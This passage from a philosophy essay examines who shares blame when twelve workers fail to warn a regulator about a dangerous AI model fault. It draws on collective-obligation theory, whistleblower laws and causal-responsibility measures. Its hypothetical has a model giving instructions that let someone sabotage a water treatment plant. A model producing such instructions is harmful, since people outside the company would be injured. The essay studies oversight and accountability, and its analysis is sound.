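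Congress could also weaken what the states have done. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on the safety of advanced models, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Lau and colleagues report that one of its authors is now rewriting it to displace only state laws that are less strict.

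Most of these laws may not fully protect the four contractors. They work for a testing firm rather than for themselves, so a law that protects "independent contractors" may not clearly cover them. A law that forbids their firm to punish them doesn't stop the client from cancelling the firm's contract. Bommasani and colleagues say that covering contractors would make companies more accountable but also raise costs, because companies might need extra reporting channels. That cost seems modest compared with the benefit of hearing from the people who have tested the model most closely.

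None of these laws does much for the two researchers. They need a safe harbour for their research more than protection from an employer.

### How protection and numbers widen the duty

If a duty can demand only so much, making it safer to warn means that more people have a duty to do so. Suppose an employee who reports the fault alone has a 50 per cent chance of losing 200,000 dollars, which is an expected loss of 100,000. If the law would on average restore half of what she lost, her expected loss falls to 50,000. If five colleagues report the fault with her, and this reduces the chance that the company punishes her to 10 per cent, her expected loss falls to 20,000 without legal compensation and 10,000 with it.

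| | Alone | With five others |
|---|---|---|
| No legal protection | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Protection that restores half the loss | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Now suppose the danger is serious enough that each person should accept a cost of up to 30,000 dollars to report it, but no more. The employee then has a duty to report it with the other five, even without the law's protection, but no duty to report it alone, even with that protection. On these invented figures, acting as a group protects her more than the law does, though a better law or a more vengeful company could reverse that.

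The expected cost of warning doesn't show whether a person could bear the worst outcome. A 10 per cent chance of losing 200,000 dollars has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 20,000, but someone with no savings might be able to bear only the second. If the other five promised to share whatever loss fell on any of them, the first would become more like the second. Legal protection that takes three years in court to obtain is also worth less to someone who has to pay rent next month or leave the country in 60 days.

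Acting as a group doesn't always make staff safer. A company might easily replace the three people who build its product, even if it can't do without its three testers. Some kinds of support lower one person's risk by raising another's, as when a colleague agrees to be the one who signs.

The employee also can't know how much safer she would be speaking up with colleagues until she asks them to join her. If she never asks, she can't excuse her silence by saying it was too dangerous to speak alone.

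## Who is to blame when nobody warns

Suppose none of the twelve consults the others, and none warns, refuses or escalates. The company releases the model on schedule. A month later somebody follows the model's instructions to sabotage a water treatment plant, and forty people fall ill. The saboteur is to blame, and perhaps the company is too. It is harder to say what the twelve are to blame for, and whether they share the blame equally.

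### How a joint duty can fail

A joint duty is only a duty to try, and all twelve could have tried and failed, so the harm alone doesn't show that any of them did wrong. Schwenkenbecher extends this to honest mistakes, such as sending the evidence to the wrong regulator. But if they could easily have avoided the mistake by checking the regulator's website, they may have failed in their duty.

Suppose the twelve agree to write on Friday, and on Thursday the only contractor with the logs deletes them. The others can no longer give the full warning, so they no longer have a joint duty to do so. On Schwenkenbecher's account, the contractor alone is to blame for the group's failure. If she keeps the logs but doesn't send them, and has no excuse, she is again to blame for the failure of the whole warning, and also for not sending her part.

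She bears so much blame only because nobody could replace her. In *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents*, Schwenkenbecher (2021) distinguishes strict joint necessity, where the act needs every available person, from wide joint necessity, where more people are available than the act needs. If one of the three testers drops out, either of the others can still send a recording.

The people a defector lets down may also be to blame. They escape blame if they did their part, or if they took credible steps to start the warning and learned from doing so that too few others would join. Neither applies to an employee who had done nothing all week and was relieved to hear that the logs were gone.

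Schwenkenbecher even holds that people with a collective obligation may use force to make others comply. This is easier to accept at the scene of an accident than in an office. The employees could put gentler pressure on the contractor by warning her that they will tell the regulator she has the logs.

If nobody acts, as in the original case, each of the twelve has failed to do her part, and together they have failed to warn the regulator. Schwenkenbecher doesn't count this as a further failing by the group itself, since the group isn't an agent. The blame falls on the twelve people, and each may be responsible for the whole failure, even if the warning didn't require all twelve.

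### What joint blame adds

An individualist could blame each of the twelve staff for not sending an email, and for nothing more. Someone who believes in joint blame would also blame the twelve together for leaving a city's water unprotected when they could have protected it. This joint blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. It would be odd to divide the number of victims by twelve and blame each staff member for poisoning three and a third people.

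Some philosophers think that how much each member of a group is to blame for depends on how closely the members are connected through shared intentions, influence on one another and common knowledge. On this view, twelve people who had all been on one call might each be to blame for much more than twelve who had never heard of one another.

In *Collective Blameworthiness and the Group's Perspective*, Blomberg and Petersson (2024) argue that a group can be to blame even if some or all of its members have done nothing wrong. In their example, the parents in a small community can either pay a school tax or keep the money for private lessons. Because so few pay, the tax raises far too little to keep a school open, and a parent who paid would only make her own children worse off. She may also know that campaigning for the school would be useless. No parent has done wrong by keeping her money,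 yet together they have given their children a much worse education than they could have provided.

Blomberg and Petersson explain this by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. A parent's individual obligation is what she ought to do given how the others will behave. Her participatory obligation is her part in what they all ought to do together. The two can conflict, and an employee who knows her colleagues will never stop work could face the same conflict.

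The main objection to blaming the whole group comes from a view of blame that goes back to John Stuart Mill. If we blame people to make them feel guilty, and guilt is a kind of punishment, then blaming the group also punishes its innocent members. It seems unfair to make an employee feel guilty who urged the others to go to the board and got no reply. It also seems incoherent, because she can hardly feel guilty about something she knows was not her fault.

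The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a group's guilt implies nothing about the guilt of its members. But the members hear the blame, so they will probably feel it anyway. Björnsson suggests that members who cared enough may fittingly feel sadness, horror or shame, but not guilt. Blomberg and Petersson have some sympathy with this view, but they argue that even guilt can be fitting. A person who identifies with her group, they say, can feel guilty from the group's point of view that "we" failed, without believing that she herself did.

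This answers the charge of incoherence well, since a tester who did everything right might well say "we let those people down" and mean it, but it does less to answer the charge of unfairness, because the guilt is still unpleasant for her. It also works only for people who can identify with the group. The six employees probably can, but a researcher who didn't know anyone else had seen the fault could hardly feel guilty on behalf of eleven strangers.

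### What each person must have known

A person shares the blame for a missing warning only if she knew, or could have found out, about the danger and had some idea, or could have got one, of what she and others could do about it. Ignorance is often an excuse, but Rosen argues that it excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. This standard can be very lenient. As Schwenkenbecher reports his view, ancient slaveholders may have been blameless because they may have been blamelessly ignorant that slavery was wrong.

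Schwenkenbecher also distinguishes people who have never thought of a possibility from people who have heard of it but wrongly reject it or think it unsettled. An employee who never imagined that the model could help a saboteur has a fairly good excuse, but one who read a colleague's post about it and assumed without checking that the colleague was exaggerating has a much worse one.

People can also be mistaken about what others believe. Schwenkenbecher imagines parents who know that a population can stay immune to a disease even if a few children go unvaccinated. Each parent thinks she is the only one who knows this, so she leaves her own child unvaccinated and relies on the others to vaccinate theirs. If enough parents do the same, the population loses its immunity.

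The three testers could all make the same mistake. Each knows that one recording is enough, but thinks the other two believe that the regulator needs all three. So each leaves the reporting to the others, and the regulator gets nothing. Any of them could have discovered the mistake by asking one question in the chat, so the mistake doesn't excuse them.

When a warning depends on everyone contributing, one person's ignorance can prevent it. If the only contractor with the logs never learned that the regulator needed them, she may be blameless, but anyone who knew this and could have told her is not blameless.

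### A measure of causal responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure how far one person's act was responsible for an outcome. If the act was a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this person's act would have decided the outcome. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

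Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, any one of his supporters could have changed the result by switching. No one else would have to switch, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If he wins by eleven votes to none, five other people would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

The same formula applies to silence. If one warning would have stopped the release and nobody gave one, each of the twelve scores 1, because each could have stopped it alone. The scores can add up to twelve because they are not shares of a total. If stopping the release would have taken six refusals and nobody refused, each person who kept working scores 1/6.

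More generally, if stopping the release takes n refusals and only m people refuse, each person who keeps working scores 1/(n − m). When it takes six refusals, the scores are as follows:

| People who refuse | Score of each person who keeps working |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 |

An employee's score therefore rises from 1/6 to 1 if five colleagues stop work, even though her own behaviour hasn't changed. This is reasonable for a measure of causation, since her decision alone now determines the outcome. But it would be strange to call her six times as blameworthy because her colleagues had the courage to stop. She may be more to blame than before if she knows they have stopped, because she can no longer say that refusing would achieve nothing.

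Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter to moral blame. Suppose again that one warning would have been enough. An employee who kept quiet to protect her bonus scores 1, and so does one who wrongly believed that an engineer had fixed the filter. So might a receptionist who had never heard of the fault but could have sent the same email. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal, which might exclude the receptionist because nobody expects her to report faults in a model.

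The measure also ignores how replaceable each person was. Suppose the regulator needs both a recording and logs. Two testers have the recording, only one contractor has the logs, and all three stay silent. Each scores 1/2, because their warning would have worked only if one other person had also spoken. The contractor scores the same as the testers even though either tester could have replaced the other and nobody could have replaced the contractor.

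*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with a similar example and proposes a measure that counts every combination of people in which someone could have made the difference. It uses the Shapley value, which considers every order in which the three could come forward and scores each person by the fraction of orders in which they complete the warning. The contractor scores 2/3 and each tester 1/6.

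Chockler and Halpern separately define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she could expect to have, given what she believed before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

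This measure understates the blame of people who leave a warning to others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a tester knows that the fault is dangerous and that one warning would be enough, but is 95 per cent sure that somebody else will give it. She sees only a 5 per cent chance that her silence will matter, so her degree of blame is 0.05. All twelve could believe the same, and each would then be almost blameless by this measure.

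Chockler and Halpern allow us to use the beliefs a person should have had instead of those she had. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known this and checked. Similarly, the tester should have asked whether anybody had written to the regulator. But the formula doesn't specify how much she should have asked, which is most of what we need to know to decide whether she is to blame.

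### "The others would not have joined me"

If it took six refusals to stop the release, and everyone else was determined to keep working, an employee can say the harm would have happened whatever she did. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) asks why anyone should be to blame for contributing to a harm that so many others were already bringing about.

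*Who Is Responsible* argues that if one person could escape blame because the harm would have happened without them, everyone involved could. A gang could then avoid blame for any crime by recruiting one more member than it needed. If two assassins shoot their victim at the same moment, both are responsible for his death, even though either could have killed him alone.

This is convincing about the assassins, and it applies quite well to an employee who spends the ten days preparing the release. It applies less well to a researcher who merely says nothing, because she takes no part in the release. If she is to blame, it is because she should have tried to warn someone or find others who would.

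The philosophers David Killoren and Bekka Williams argue that in some overdetermined cases the individuals make up a group agent that breaks an obligation although no individual does. This could fit the company, or the six employees if they use their chat to make decisions. It is harder to apply to the twelve, unless a group agent can be much looser than Collins allows.

Whichever view is right, the excuse depends on why the employee believed the others were unwilling. If she asked the nine other employees and contractors to stop work and they all refused, she has a good reason for not stopping alone. If she only assumed they would refuse, her excuse is weaker, because they may have been assuming the same about her.

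Suppose she never asked, and it turns out that all nine would have said no. Asking them would not have stopped the release, so it seems wrong to blame her for the harm. But she is just as much at fault for not asking as if they had been willing, because she didn't know what they would say. If five of them would have joined her, her excuse was false, and she shares the blame for a release that they could have stopped. Goodin argues that she also can't use the excuse if she would have said no herself.

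A post that nobody answers is weaker evidence than nine refusals, because some people may not have read it. An employee who gets no reply should usually ask again, perhaps in private. Similarly, the OpenAI staff who urged managers to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting have a better answer to their critics than any colleague who agreed but kept quiet.

### Can we blame a group that had no duty?

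If Collins is right, the twelve never had a duty as a group. People who fell ill may still say that "they" should have warned someone, and mean all twelve.

One answer is that blaming the group is a mistake. Blomberg and Petersson treat blame as a fitting response when someone has broken an obligation without an excuse. If the group had no obligation, it can't have broken one. The people who fell ill can still blame the tester who never asked her colleagues, or the manager who ignored a report, and they can say with Held that the twelve should have organised, but in each case they would be blaming individuals for their own failings.

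De Haan gives the other answer, that a group can be responsible for something without having broken a duty of its own. This explains why it seems natural to blame "them" even when we can't say which of them did wrong.

According to Blomberg and Petersson, the philosopher Rowan Mellor accepts that groups can have obligations but thinks it is fitting to resent only individuals, and only those who lacked due concern for the victims. Blomberg and Petersson object that we would then resent each person's lack of concern, not the group's failure to meet its obligation, which makes it less plausible that the group had an obligation at all.

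The first answer seems better if blaming the twelve means accusing them of jointly wronging the people who fell ill, because it is hard to see how they could have done that without owing those people something jointly. But we can also hold people answerable in a weaker sense, by asking them to explain what happened and help put it right. We can ask this of all twelve even if they had no joint duty. An investigator would need to hear from each of them, because no single account would explain why nobody warned.
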